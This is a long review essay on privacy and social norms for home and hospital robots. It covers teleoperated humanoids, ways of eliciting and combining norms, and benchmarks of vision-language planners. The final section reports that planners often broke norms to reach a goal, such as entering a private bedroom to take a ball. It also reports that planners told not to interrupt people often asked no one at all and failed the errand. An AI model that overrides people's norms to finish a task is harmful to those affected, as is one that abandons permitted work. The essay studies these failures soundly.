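**The husband** asks what his wife said to her sister on the phone. Spouses often tell each other such things, but each normally chooses when, and she was speaking in confidence. The robot should tell him to ask her, without hinting that there is something to find out. If she has asked him to manage her tablets, he is also her carer. The robot can then tell him that she has stopped taking them, but it shouldn't repeat the rest of the call.

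**The doctor** has a stronger claim, since treating her safely depends on knowing what she takes, but patients normally tell their doctors this themselves. The robot could offer to send a note or remind her before her next appointment. If she agrees to the note, other norms limit what the doctor may do with it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who seeks colleagues' help with a diagnosis by sharing a patient's symptoms but not the patient's name.

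**The manufacturer**, which has no part in her marriage or her treatment, wants the recording to improve the robot's speech recognition. It may say that the owner accepted terms that allow such recordings, but if her husband bought the robot, he was the one who consented, even though the information is about her. The robot can report that its gripper jammed on a coat hanger without sending any sound. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information. That would help here, because an advertising company could later buy the manufacturer along with its recordings.

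The robot can't work out how to answer any of the three just from having heard the call in a bedroom. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places. Several contexts can overlap in one room, such as a marriage, a course of treatment and a commercial service, and each has its own norms.

The robot could also learn the same fact by seeing that a packet of tablets stays full. Nissenbaum calls this sort of inference moving up a "data food chain", from simple data to the conclusions software can draw from them. A household rule against repeating conversations wouldn't cover this, so the rule should apply to the fact itself, however the robot learned it.

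In contextual integrity, Nissenbaum starts by presuming that established norms are right. When a new practice breaks one, she would compare the two by asking whose interests each serves, how each fits with ethical and political values, and which better serves the purposes of the context. She acknowledges the objection that norms may be established only because they suit powerful people. In a home where a husband has always read his wife's messages, for example, a robot that learned from the family's habits would help him keep doing so. Many families also have no established norm about a machine that walks around and listens. Nissenbaum thinks one can still judge such a practice directly by its effects on interests, values and purposes, but household members may disagree about those too.

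### What households did with earlier robots

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and asked the people who refused to use them or stopped using them why. They conclude in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017) that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and useful for them to continue.

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017) draws on interviews with 21 participants who had Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot 30 centimetres high. It read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases. All but one participant put it in the living room. The six rounds produced 97 interviews out of a possible 126, and some participants stopped using the robot before the end. One person answered for each household, so the study has mostly second-hand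 evidence of whether the others wanted the robot there.

In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf and colleagues report that users' ratings of the robot fell at first and rose later, and they attribute the rise to growing familiarity. But if the people who disliked the robot had stopped answering by then, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

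Familiarity may make privacy harder to protect. The 2017 framework includes a phase in which people use a device routinely and notice it only when they attend to it. One couple in the study by Li and colleagues predicted that they would get so used to the robot that they wouldn't notice it capturing financial documents. A recording light doesn't warn people who no longer notice it, so the robot may have to vary the signal or occasionally ask the household whether it still wants the same settings.

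Households also change their habits to suit a robot. Researchers have studied this mostly with robot vacuum cleaners. *Robots in the Wild* draws on 149 visits to 30 households over six months, and Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, followed nine households, also for six months. Owners pick up clutter and move things so the vacuum can get through, and in some families cleaning becomes the teenagers' job. Not everyone will accept such changes. A father in the study by Li and colleagues said fitting his routine around a robot would feel like being "held hostage" in his own home.

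*The robot that stayed*, a follow-up study of families with a "retired" social robot, examines how emotional attachment and symbolic meaning led them to keep it after they stopped using it. Attachment can also discourage people from using privacy controls. One woman told Li and colleagues that she would probably feel bad about turning a robot off. If a family keeps a retired robot for sentimental reasons, somebody should still delete what it recorded.

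### Robots on sale for homes in 2026

Karotz couldn't follow anyone into a bedroom or open a drawer. In an online study for *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) found that people worry more about privacy as robots become better at moving around and handling things. Two humanoid robots that went on sale for homes in the past year show how much these worries depend on design.

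The first is NEO, made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a soft knitted suit. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, pre-orders opened in October 2025 and customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month.

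On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy", such as answering the door. Company videos also show the robot carrying a cup to the kitchen and watering a plant, according to SMARTmania. For complex jobs that NEO doesn't know, such as laundry, the owner can book a session in "Expert Mode", and a 1X employee takes over remotely. The page says the employee will "supervise" the robot, but DroneXL (2025) quotes chief executive Bernt Børnich, via Engadget, as saying that teleoperators would do much of the work in the beginning.

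Early demonstrations support Børnich's description. DroneXL reports that NEO took five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater. SMARTmania describes a similar test for journalists, in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. These results are about a year old, so NEO may now be faster and do more by itself.

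During a session, the employee can see through the robot's cameras and hear through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The cameras give a wide view from about an adult's eye level. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on a table. SMARTmania also says the robot never enters a forbidden room, so it couldn't clean an off-limits bathroom even by itself, whereas Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the restriction as applying under remote control. A buyer would need 1X to confirm which is right.

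TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes company answers saying that owners can decline to have their data used to improve NEO. Opting out affects what 1X does with the data, but an owner who then books an expert is still letting a stranger look around the house.

The other robot is the U1, from the Shenzhen company UBTech. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) reports that it has silicone skin and "emotional AI". The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion* says it can talk, sit, stand and walk on flat floors, but can't climb stairs or do chores. Prices start at 119,800 yuan (about $17,650), and UBTech planned to begin deliveries in China in mid-September 2026. News reports of the launch don't mention a remote operator, and the U1 has less need of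 one because it doesn't do chores.

UBTech says that the U1 stores conversations and memories in encrypted form on the robot itself and doesn't upload them. If so, the manufacturer in the bedroom example would get nothing. The husband could still get access, because he lives with the robot and may know its password. The U1 also creates new information by estimating people's moods from their faces and voices. It could have a record that a wife was unhappy on Tuesday evening even if she never told anyone. The record could also be wrong. UBTech claims over 90% accuracy across more than 20 emotional states, but The Indian Express' *UBTech brings companion robots closer to consumers with new U1 humanoid series* notes that nobody has independently verified this in real-world settings. It adds that some versions could copy a real person's face and voice, so a robot might imitate a former partner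 who never agreed to it.

### An operator nobody can see

BGR reports that defenders of teleoperated robots compare the operator with a visiting worker, such as a plumber. The comparison is fair in that people already let strangers into their homes to do jobs. But residents can see who a plumber is and where she goes, they can put their letters away before letting her in, and she sees nothing more once she leaves. By contrast, a robot is already indoors when the operator connects, and nobody sees the operator's face. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. They remove the reciprocity of a street, where people can see who is looking at them.

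1X has partly made up for this loss. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule the session and then let the remote operator in by voice or phone, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. This is rather like knocking, except that only the owner's permission is needed, not that of other people in the home.

Suppose the owner lets an operator connect to the robot from her office, and her son comes home early with a friend. Neither boy has agreed to be watched, and the friend doesn't know what the robot's coloured lights mean. The robot should say aloud that a person is watching and listening, both when the operator connects and whenever somebody new comes in. The household could also require the owner's permission to let an operator connect, but allow anyone to send the operator out of the room they are in. A lodger might abuse this to keep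 the robot out of the kitchen, but a dirty kitchen is a smaller problem than being watched against your will, and the household can take it up with the lodger.

Slow work makes these visits longer. At two minutes a garment, a basket of 20 would keep an operator in the home for 40 minutes. Blurring doesn't stop the operator from overhearing conversations in that time. If the woman in the bedroom mentions her antidepressants on the phone to her sister during a session, the operator will still know about them after the recording is deleted.

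The unseen operator may also be a member of the family. 1X advertises that owners can drive NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues worried that a housemate might leave a robot recording and later listen to what somebody else had done that day. A jealous husband would probably care more than a 1X employee about who came to lunch. The robot should make the same announcement whoever is driving it, and the owner shouldn't be able to turn the announcement off. These rules wouldn't stop a hacker, so people who don't trust the software also need a way to cut off the robot's sensors by hand. Almost all the households in the study wanted physical controls such as an off button or a lens cover.

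Operators need rules of their own. The Robot Report, a trade publication, suggests that 1X offer NEO as a way for people to do domestic work remotely, be open about when a person is in control and protect the operators' anonymity. Anonymity protects workers from harassment, but it also means that a family can't tell whether the person who saw their unpaid bills last week is operating the robot again. 1X could give each operator a fixed number or alias, so that a household could refuse someone or complain about them without learning their name. 1X would also have to tell operators what to do if they see someone hit a child. A remote operator may not know which town the house is in, and so may be unable to report it to the authorities as a visiting cleaner might.

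## Finding out and storing the norms of a place

A robot can start with general defaults, such as letting anyone at home send a remote operator out of the room, but it then has to learn the norms of a particular ward or family. Most wards and families have never written theirs down. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its new robot may enter a patient's room without knocking. The staff manual doesn't mention it, and two nurses give different answers. Somebody has to collect such answers, and the robot has to store them with a record of how far to trust each one.

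### Asking people what one does here

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a nurse-assistant robot to explain how a designer could find out and store a community's norms. Researchers first ask community members for their norms to build a "starting norm base". Software uses this base to propose actions, and people correct the proposals. The physical robot starts work only once the proposals are reliable.

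For a hospital robot, the community would be the staff and patients. But for their experiments, Malle and colleagues recruited people online and showed them pictures of everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. In the first study, 80 people each saw four of eight scenes and had up to a minute per scene to type what came to mind. Some listed what one is "supposed to do here", and others listed what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "read" and "read books".

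In this study, 70 of the 80 prescriptions that people named most often (ten per scene) belonged to only one scene. Malle's group also reported in 2019 that most prescriptions belonged to a single scene. Prohibitions were shared between scenes more often, and only 37 of 80 belonged to a single scene.

The second study gave 100 people a list of 14 actions for each of four scenes and asked for a yes or no to each action. Seven of the actions came from the first study's answers for that scene and seven from its answers for other scenes. More than 90% recognised a scene's own prescriptions, but about half also said yes to prescriptions from other scenes. For prohibitions, between 70% and 82% said yes, whether the prohibition came from that scene or another.

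Malle and colleagues take the high recognition rates as a sign of strong consensus, but people may also accept a rule because it sounds plausible. If a robot asks "Is it forbidden to enter without knocking?", a helpful nurse might say yes without ever having thought about it. The open question "What do you do before you go into a patient's room?" doesn't suggest an answer, though she may forget to mention something she does every day. It therefore makes sense to start with open questions and then have other people check the resulting rules, with some false ones mixed in.

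For a nurse-assistant robot, the researchers would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews to the surveys. They suggest starting with about a dozen contexts, such as a hallway, a staff break room and a patient's room. Their scale for the strength of a norm now runs from −1 (prohibited) to +1 (prescribed). The robot may first learn to keep quiet in a patient's room, and later to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medicine. These norms stop contradicting each other once the robot treats "in a patient's room, bringing medicine" as a separate context.

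People correct the norm base in what the researchers call a norm learning game. A teacher tells the software that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medicine, and the software lists the steps it would take. The teacher can then point out three kinds of mistake:

- The software has the wrong context.
- It lacks a norm, for instance that it needs the chief physician's permission to collect pain medication.
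- It ranks two norms wrongly, for instance by going through an open door before announcing itself.

The game is especially useful for prohibitions, because a robot on a well-run ward may never see anyone break one. As of 2020, the researchers had not yet tested the whole procedure.

### Do people expect the same of a robot as of a nurse?

The pictures in these surveys show a person in a role, such as a waitress, so the robot would learn norms meant for humans. Surveys comparing robot and human caregivers support this approach, since they found little evidence that people hold the two to different ethical standards. But other experiments have found differences.

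Michael Laakasuo of the University of Helsinki and co-workers ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, after a field study with 30. Participants read about a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They accepted forced medication less from a robot nurse than from a human one. They also preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's wishes. So people seem to apply the same norm to both, but more strictly to the robot.

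Maartje de Graaf, who led the home studies of Karotz, worked with Malle to compare how people judge the behaviour of humans and robots. In their experiment, as described in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), each participant read about behaviours by either a human or a robot and rated how desirable, intentional and surprising they were. In one story, a nurse brings a big present to a sick boy. De Graaf and Malle published one list of behaviours that people judged the same way for humans and robots, and another of behaviours that they judged differently. A designer can't tell from these lists how people would judge other behaviours.

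Evidence about software supports the same conclusion as the robot-nurse experiments. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used games in which a person or a language model splits money. When the other player could not refuse, people judged the model's offers less appropriate than a human's, although the most common answer stayed the same. They did not object to machines enforcing norms. These games are weak evidence about hospital robots, but they also suggest that the norms for machines and humans are similar and differ mainly in strength.

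A hospital can reasonably start with the norms its nurses follow, but it should measure again how strongly people hold those norms when they apply to a robot. A patient who doesn't mind a familiar nurse walking in may feel differently about a robot with a camera.

### Combining what two nurses say

The robot then has to combine people's answers. It can do this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) and which keeps missing evidence separate from contrary evidence. Vasanth Sarathy, Malle and others applied the theory to norms in 2017.

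Take the claim "entering without knocking is forbidden". A witness's evidence has a total weight of 1, called mass. She can put some of it on "forbidden", some on "not forbidden", and the rest on "unknown", which means that either could be true. Two numbers then describe how well the evidence supports the claim:

- Belief is the mass that directly supports it, here the mass on "forbidden".
- Plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, here "forbidden" plus "unknown". It equals 1 minus the belief in "not forbidden".

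Suppose witness 1 is a nurse who is fairly sure that people must knock, so the robot gives 0.6 to "forbidden" and 0.4 to "unknown". Witness 2 also thinks so but remembers colleagues walking straight in. Her masses are 0.5 for "forbidden", 0.2 for "not forbidden" and 0.3 for "unknown". To combine the two, the robot multiplies every mass from one witness by every mass from the other:

| | Witness 2: forbidden (0.5) | Witness 2: not forbidden (0.2) | Witness 2: unknown (0.3) |
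|---|---|---|---|
| Witness 1: forbidden (0.6) | 0.30, forbidden | 0.12, conflict | 0.18, forbidden |
| Witness 1: unknown (0.4) | 0.20, forbidden | 0.08, not forbidden | 0.12, unknown |

When one witness is undecided, the product goes to whatever the other one supports. The two witnesses contradict each other in only one cell, so the conflict K is 0.12. Dempster's combination rule discards this part and divides the rest by 1 − K, or 0.88, so that the masses again add up to 1:

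- forbidden: (0.30 + 0.18 + 0.20) / 0.88 = 0.77
- not forbidden: 0.08 / 0.88 = 0.09
- unknown: 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.14

The belief that entering without knocking is forbidden is therefore 0.77, and its plausibility is 0.77 + 0.14 = 0.91. The robot stores the interval [0.77, 0.91].

If the robot stored only a probability of 0.77 that it may not walk in, that would imply a probability of 0.23 that it may. The interval [0.77, 0.91] shows that only 0.09 of the mass supports walking in, while 0.14 supports neither answer and could still move either way. The difference is clearer in extreme cases. If nobody has told the robot anything, the interval is [0, 1]. If it has plenty of evidence that divides evenly, the interval is [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability would probably be 0.5 in both cases, but the robot should behave differently. In the first case, it should ask someone. In the second, another opinion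 would hardly help, so it should find out why people disagree.

The theory doesn't include a method for setting the masses, so a designer has to decide, for example, that a nurse's "I'm fairly sure" means 0.6, and perhaps that a temporary nurse's answer should count for less. The rule also assumes that the witnesses are independent. Three nurses who each give 0.6 to "forbidden" and 0.4 to "unknown" produce a combined belief of 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. If all three are repeating what the same manager told them, the robot has only one piece of evidence and the belief should still be 0.6.

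### Pepper asks its way around a campus

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used such intervals on a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it to ten places at Penn State University, two each of five types: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. It knew six actions, including walking, listening, talking loudly and talking quietly, but not where it could do them. In each place it went through the same steps:

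1. Pepper turned its head and filmed the room. An existing neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes got similar numbers.
2. The software compared these numbers with the averages it had stored for earlier rooms. If they were too far from all of them, it called the room unknown, and otherwise it named a type. (The paper says "below" the distance threshold where the method needs "above", presumably a slip.)
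3. Pepper said its guess aloud, and the experimenter typed the correct label.
4. The software updated its averages or made new ones, and deleted the images. To avoid forgetting earlier types of room, it retrained on artificial examples that it generated from the stored averages and their spread.
5. Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about whether an action was permissible there. The experimenter typed the answers.
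6. For a new norm, a yes produced the interval [1, 1] and a no produced [0, 0]. If Pepper already had a norm for that type of room, it adjusted the interval.

Learning a place took about 58 seconds, and the questions took about 10 more. Pepper correctly recognised four of the five places of a new type and four of the five of a type it had already seen. Ten places are too few to measure accuracy well, and a current vision-language model can probably name a kitchen without this training.

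In the first library, the experimenter said that Pepper couldn't talk quietly, so the robot stored [0, 0]. In the second, the experimenter said it could, and the interval became [0, 0.5]. The second answer usefully widened the interval, but the first shouldn't have produced complete certainty. Dempster's rule can't combine a certain no with a certain yes, because K is then 1 and the robot would have to divide by zero. Ayub and Wagner must have used some other formula, which the paper doesn't give. Unlike Dempster's rule, that formula also seems to depend on the order of the answers, since other mixed answers produced [0.5, 1].

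Pepper stored norms by type of room, so it combined the answers about the two libraries, which also lost information. Perhaps the first library had a strict rule of silence and the second didn't. Both answers would then have been certain, yet Pepper ended up unsure about both libraries. A robot that combined the hospital's oncology and post-partum units in the same way would be unsure about both units.

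The bathroom is the most awkward case because Pepper had already filmed the room to recognise it before learning that it may not capture images there. Pepper also learned that it may listen there, which many people would dispute. A single experimenter gave all the answers, based on earlier norm research, so the test shows that Pepper could store norms but not that the norms were right. Ayub and Wagner assume that the answers are correct and leave choosing actions from the stored norms to future work. In private places, a person should tell the robot where it is before it turns on its camera.

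### One set of rules, different people and objects

If two places share a rule, a robot shouldn't have to learn it twice. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate the rules from the people and objects they apply to. The abstract part, which they call an institution, consists of roles, actions, artifacts (objects) and the norms that link them. A domain consists of the people and robots in one place, their behaviours, the physical objects around them, and a list of who can do what with which object. A grounding connects an institution to a domain. When children play football in a meadow, for example, the grounding makes two trees the goalposts and Tom the goalkeeper.

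The rule about knocking could look like this in their notation:

- must((entrant, announce, entrance))
- before((entrant, announce, entrance), (entrant, enter, room))

Both norms are needed because the second only sets the order of the two actions if both happen. A robot that never announced itself would still satisfy it.

On a ward with doors, a nurse can ground "announce" as knocking, and a robot without arms can ground it as saying hello. On a ward with curtains around the beds, the entrance is a curtain, so everyone has to speak. Tomic and colleagues call a grounding admissible if everyone in a role can carry out its obligations and each role has the right number of people. If a robot can neither knock nor speak, no grounding with the robot as an entrant is admissible, and the hospital can find this out before sending it to the ward.

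The software can also check whether a sequence of events follows the rules. In one example, the robot Nao gives Sally cash and gets a battery, which satisfies all the norms for a sale. In another, Sally hands back the cash instead. Both still give and take in the right order, but this doesn't count as a sale because the norms require the seller to hand over goods.

Tomic and colleagues tried the framework on a game with robots. A catcher chases a runner, who has to visit letters on the floor and say a word beginning with each one. Two robots played first. The researchers then let a child take over as runner by changing only the grounding of that role. They took no measurements, so the demonstration shows that the separation works in software but not how well people and robots play together.

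The framework allows a person only one role in an institution, but in a home the same man may be the robot's owner, a parent and the person it cares for. The researchers left to later work the cases where several institutions apply at once, such as a game and the school where children play it. They also mention but don't solve the problem of learning an institution by watching people, so somebody still has to collect the rules.

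### Rules with vague words

Many norms contain words such as "close", "quiet" or "busy", which have no exact limits. Fuzzy logic lets a robot use these words in if-then rules. A distance of two metres, for instance, can be "medium" to degree 0.7 and "low" to degree 0.5 at the same time. The degrees measure how well each word fits the distance. They are not probabilities, because the words are vague even when the robot knows the distance exactly.

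A robot might have the rule "if the nurse is busy and the message is not urgent, wait a long time". If the nurse counts as "busy" to degree 0.7 and the message as "not urgent" to degree 0.9, the usual method applies the rule at the lower of the two, 0.7. A robot with a sharp cut-off for "busy" might instead wait for a nurse with four tasks but interrupt one with three.

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) uses fuzzy rules at two points. The first set gives a social meaning to what the robot's sensors detect. The planning software then chooses an action, and a second set checks whether it is socially adequate before the robot carries it out. SONAR can also adapt the meanings of the words in its rules while it runs, so "close" can mean a greater distance in one society than in another.

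The researchers tested SONAR on a Nao robot in 50 casual conversations, including some role-play in which one person outranked the other. A language model wrote Nao's replies. People found these conversations more positive and enjoyable than those with a comparison robot, and trusted Nao more. But the comparison robot also lacked SONAR's proactive behaviour, so people may simply have preferred a robot that took the initiative. The researchers tested how well SONAR adapts to different societies only in computer simulations, where it needed relatively little data.

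### Learning from ratings

People often find it easier to judge an action than to state the rule behind it. A robot can therefore propose or show an action, ask people to rate how appropriate it is, and learn to predict the ratings. MANNERS-DB is a dataset of such ratings for robot actions in simulated living-room scenes.

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) have the robot learn from both instructions about what to do and numerical ratings. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* treats the norms of a context as a reward function, which gives each action a score. One algorithm searches for the scores that would make the teacher's instructions and ratings most likely. So far the test environment is only a simple grid world.

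There is good reason for a robot to accept both instruction and evaluation. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, 89.5% of participants used both to teach a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that the choice depends on the robot's latest performance, its overall progress and how much the teacher has come to trust it. A robot that accepted only ratings would frustrate a nurse who wanted to tell it to knock first, and it might need dozens of low scores to learn that rule.

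Another drawback of ratings is that they don't show which behavior caused the score. If a nurse gives one out of five to a robot that enters without knocking and then stops beside the bed, she may dislike the missing knock, how close the robot stopped, or both. To find out, the robot has to vary one thing at a time, which means doing something inappropriate on purpose, so it should do this in a simulation rather than in a patient's room.

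### A new ward, a changed rule or two nurses who disagree

Each method copes with some changes better than others:

| Method | New ward | Changed rule | Disagreeing informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and learning game | Start from another ward's norms and let staff correct them | Staff must correct every norm it affects | Records how many people named or accepted the norm |
| Dempster-Shafer intervals | Start at [0, 1] and ask | Old evidence resists the change | Shows the conflict, if the robot stores K |
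| Pepper's system | Reuses norms from rooms of the same type | Notices only if it happens to ask again | Widens the interval but forgets who said what |
| Institution | Change the grounding, or the rules if the ward works differently | Change the norm once for all wards that use it | Someone must choose one version first |
| Fuzzy rules | Keep the rules and adjust what the words mean | Rewrite the rule, unless only a word's meaning has changed | May settle on a compromise that suits nobody |
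| Ratings | Collect new ratings | Old ratings keep affecting the scores | An average can hide the disagreement |

A robot that combines reports with Dempster's rule may keep believing in a norm after it has changed. Suppose five nurses have each told the robot that it must knock, and it gives each report a mass of 0.6 for "forbidden" and 0.4 for "unknown". Its belief that entering without knocking is forbidden is now 0.99. The ward manager then announces that knocking is no longer necessary, and the robot gives her report 0.9 for "not forbidden" and 0.1 for "unknown". After it combines her report with the others, its belief that it must knock is still 0.91. Dempster's rule doesn't take into account when each report was made, so the nurses' five reports outweigh the manager's, although they describe a norm that no longer exists.

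The robot should store who gave each answer and when. It can then move part of the mass from old answers to "unknown", or all of it when someone with authority over the ward changes the rule. It should still watch what people do afterwards, because they may not follow the new rule.

Disagreement can show that the robot has defined the context too broadly. Suppose the robot is learning whether entering a room without knocking is forbidden. A day nurse gives 0.9 to "forbidden" and a night nurse gives 0.9 to "not forbidden", each leaving 0.1 for "unknown". The combined interval is [0.47, 0.53], which looks like precise knowledge that the evidence is evenly balanced, but the conflict of 0.81 shows that something is wrong. Perhaps the night staff don't knock because it wakes the patients, in which case both nurses are right and the robot needs separate norms for day and night. Averaging ratings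 can also hide this kind of disagreement. If three day nurses give one out of five and three night nurses give five, the average is three, the same as if all six thought it didn't much matter.

A robot can't create a new context every time people disagree about a norm, or it would soon have a separate norm for each nurse and hour, with hardly any evidence for any of them. Wen's doctoral dissertation (2023) shows how a system can choose how specific a norm should be based on the strength of the available evidence. On a new ward, the robot could start with a norm for the whole hospital, then give the ward its own norm once enough answers from there differed.

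People can still disagree when they are given the same rule. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), participants had to work out which object a request referred to, given a norm that should help them decide. For the norm of generally cleaning up hazards first, 41% of the votes fully matched the researchers' expected answer. Across the seven norms, this share ranged from 37% to 65%. Agreement between participants ranged from −0.11 to 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest figures come from only two questions each, but agreement was only 0.22 even for the norm with the most data (145 votes on 16 questions).

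To deal with this kind of disagreement, a hospital has to ask staff about specific cases instead of asking for the rule again. The cases might include a patient who is asleep, a door that is already open or a nurse who has called the robot in. If staff agree about most cases, the robot can store those answers as separate norms. For the others it needs a default, and knocking softly is a reasonable one, because an unnecessary knock usually does less harm than entering while someone is undressed.

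## Whether current AI models notice norms that nobody states

Once staff agree that a robot should knock softly, they can tell it to. But nobody can list every norm of a ward or a home in advance, so a robot on an unfamiliar errand will encounter norms that nobody has mentioned. Designers hope that vision-language models can infer these norms, because the models have learned from huge amounts of human-made text and images. Recent tests suggest that the models can identify many common norms when asked, but often don't act on them unless someone asks about them.

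### From a camera image to a plan

A vision-language model plans by choosing from a fixed list of actions, which other software carries out. In *NormAct*, the list has 18 actions, including moving to an object, taking it, knocking, speaking to someone and waiting. After each round of actions, the model gets a new image and either continues or marks the task as finished.

Suppose a visitor asks a hospital robot to fetch a wheelchair, and the nearest one has a coat on the seat. The norm against taking things that others are using can get lost at three points:

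- **Seeing the evidence.** The model doesn't register the coat, or takes it for part of the chair.
- **Inferring the norm.** It registers the coat but doesn't conclude that somebody is using the wheelchair.
- **Turning the norm into action.** It writes that it should ask first, but its plan still has the robot take the chair.

Someone loses their wheelchair in all three cases, but a better camera would help only in the first. *NormAct* scores the model's planned actions without considering its written reasoning.

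The software also has to consult the model at the right moment. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a rubbish bin on wheels, which a researcher secretly drove around a university café for five days. The bin approached people 106 times, sometimes deliberately from behind or during a conversation, so that the team could record people's reactions. Sixty-four of these approaches ended with people showing no interest.

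Bu and colleagues then designed software that consults a model only when somebody's gaze shifts, or when the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone whose gaze hasn't shifted. This cut the number of queries from 487 to 129. A person who keeps eating may be ignoring the robot or may not have noticed it, so the software samples several answers from the model. If they disagree too much, the robot gathers more evidence before it decides. The team tested the software on recordings, so its mistakes didn't affect anyone in the café.

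### What models know when someone asks

The simplest way to test a model's knowledge of norms is to ask it about them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about five norms, including knocking before entering a room and keeping one's place in a queue. The paper also presented each story as a four-panel comic strip. The models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

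The models averaged 95.3% on the text and 83.6% on the comics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best, with 92.5% on the comics. The hardest stories involved a character who scolds bystanders for not scolding someone who broke a norm.

These scores probably overstate how well the models notice unstated norms. The norms are very familiar, six of the eight questions needed only a yes or no, and asking "What is the norm?" reveals that there is one. Two of the researchers set the answer key, although two outsiders each checked the stories for one norm and agreed with nearly all of the key's answers. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and drew the comics, but it came first on a small set of comics that another program drew.

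*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of real activities. A model had to pick the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe, and the expected answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there.

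The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both parts right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly less than it could have got by always choosing the same option. When the researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks, they traced over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to misreading the scene.

The gap between models and people comes partly from how Rezaei and colleagues selected the questions. They discarded questions that language models could answer without the video, which made the test harder for models. Two people also validated each remaining question, and the researchers settled disagreements, so other people were more likely to agree with the answers. All the annotators were from the United States, and the models saw frames without sound. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do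 better.

### What planners do when nobody mentions the norm

*NormAct* tests whether a model follows a norm while doing another task. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the model can reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, it has to get to a bin across the road, with a pedestrian crossing in view.

Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, planned every scene with three levels of hint. At the first level, they got only the goal. At the second, they also got a broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and at the third, they got the exact rule, such as to use the crossing. Each level had 1,650 trials.

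| Hint | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal | Followed it but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| Exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, but in 779 trials, nearly half of the total, they broke the norm to do so. The broad reminder improved their results even though it contains no specific rule, which suggests that they had already learned many of the rules but hadn't applied them. But even when given the exact rule, they broke it in more than a third of trials.

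The averages combine tasks with very different results. In one task, the planner is a guest looking for a friend's ball, which is in somebody's bedroom. The planners respected the bedroom's privacy in 0.7% of trials without a hint and in 71.3% with the exact rule. They never put a mop back after using it unless they had a hint. With queues, the broad reminder worked slightly better than the exact rule (35.3% versus 32.0%).

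The task about interruptions is the most relevant to a messenger robot. The planner is lost and has to ask for directions, and the polite choice is to ask someone who isn't in a conversation. Giving the planner the exact rule, not to interrupt people who are talking, raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%. But the share of trials in which it followed the norm and also asked somebody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of all trials with the exact rule, the planner interrupted nobody but got no directions. A hospital robot told not to interrupt nurses could fail in the same way, by never delivering its message.

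The researchers' error analysis fits this example. As the hints became more exact, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are rough because a language model sorted the errors and a human checker agreed with it on only 97 of 120.

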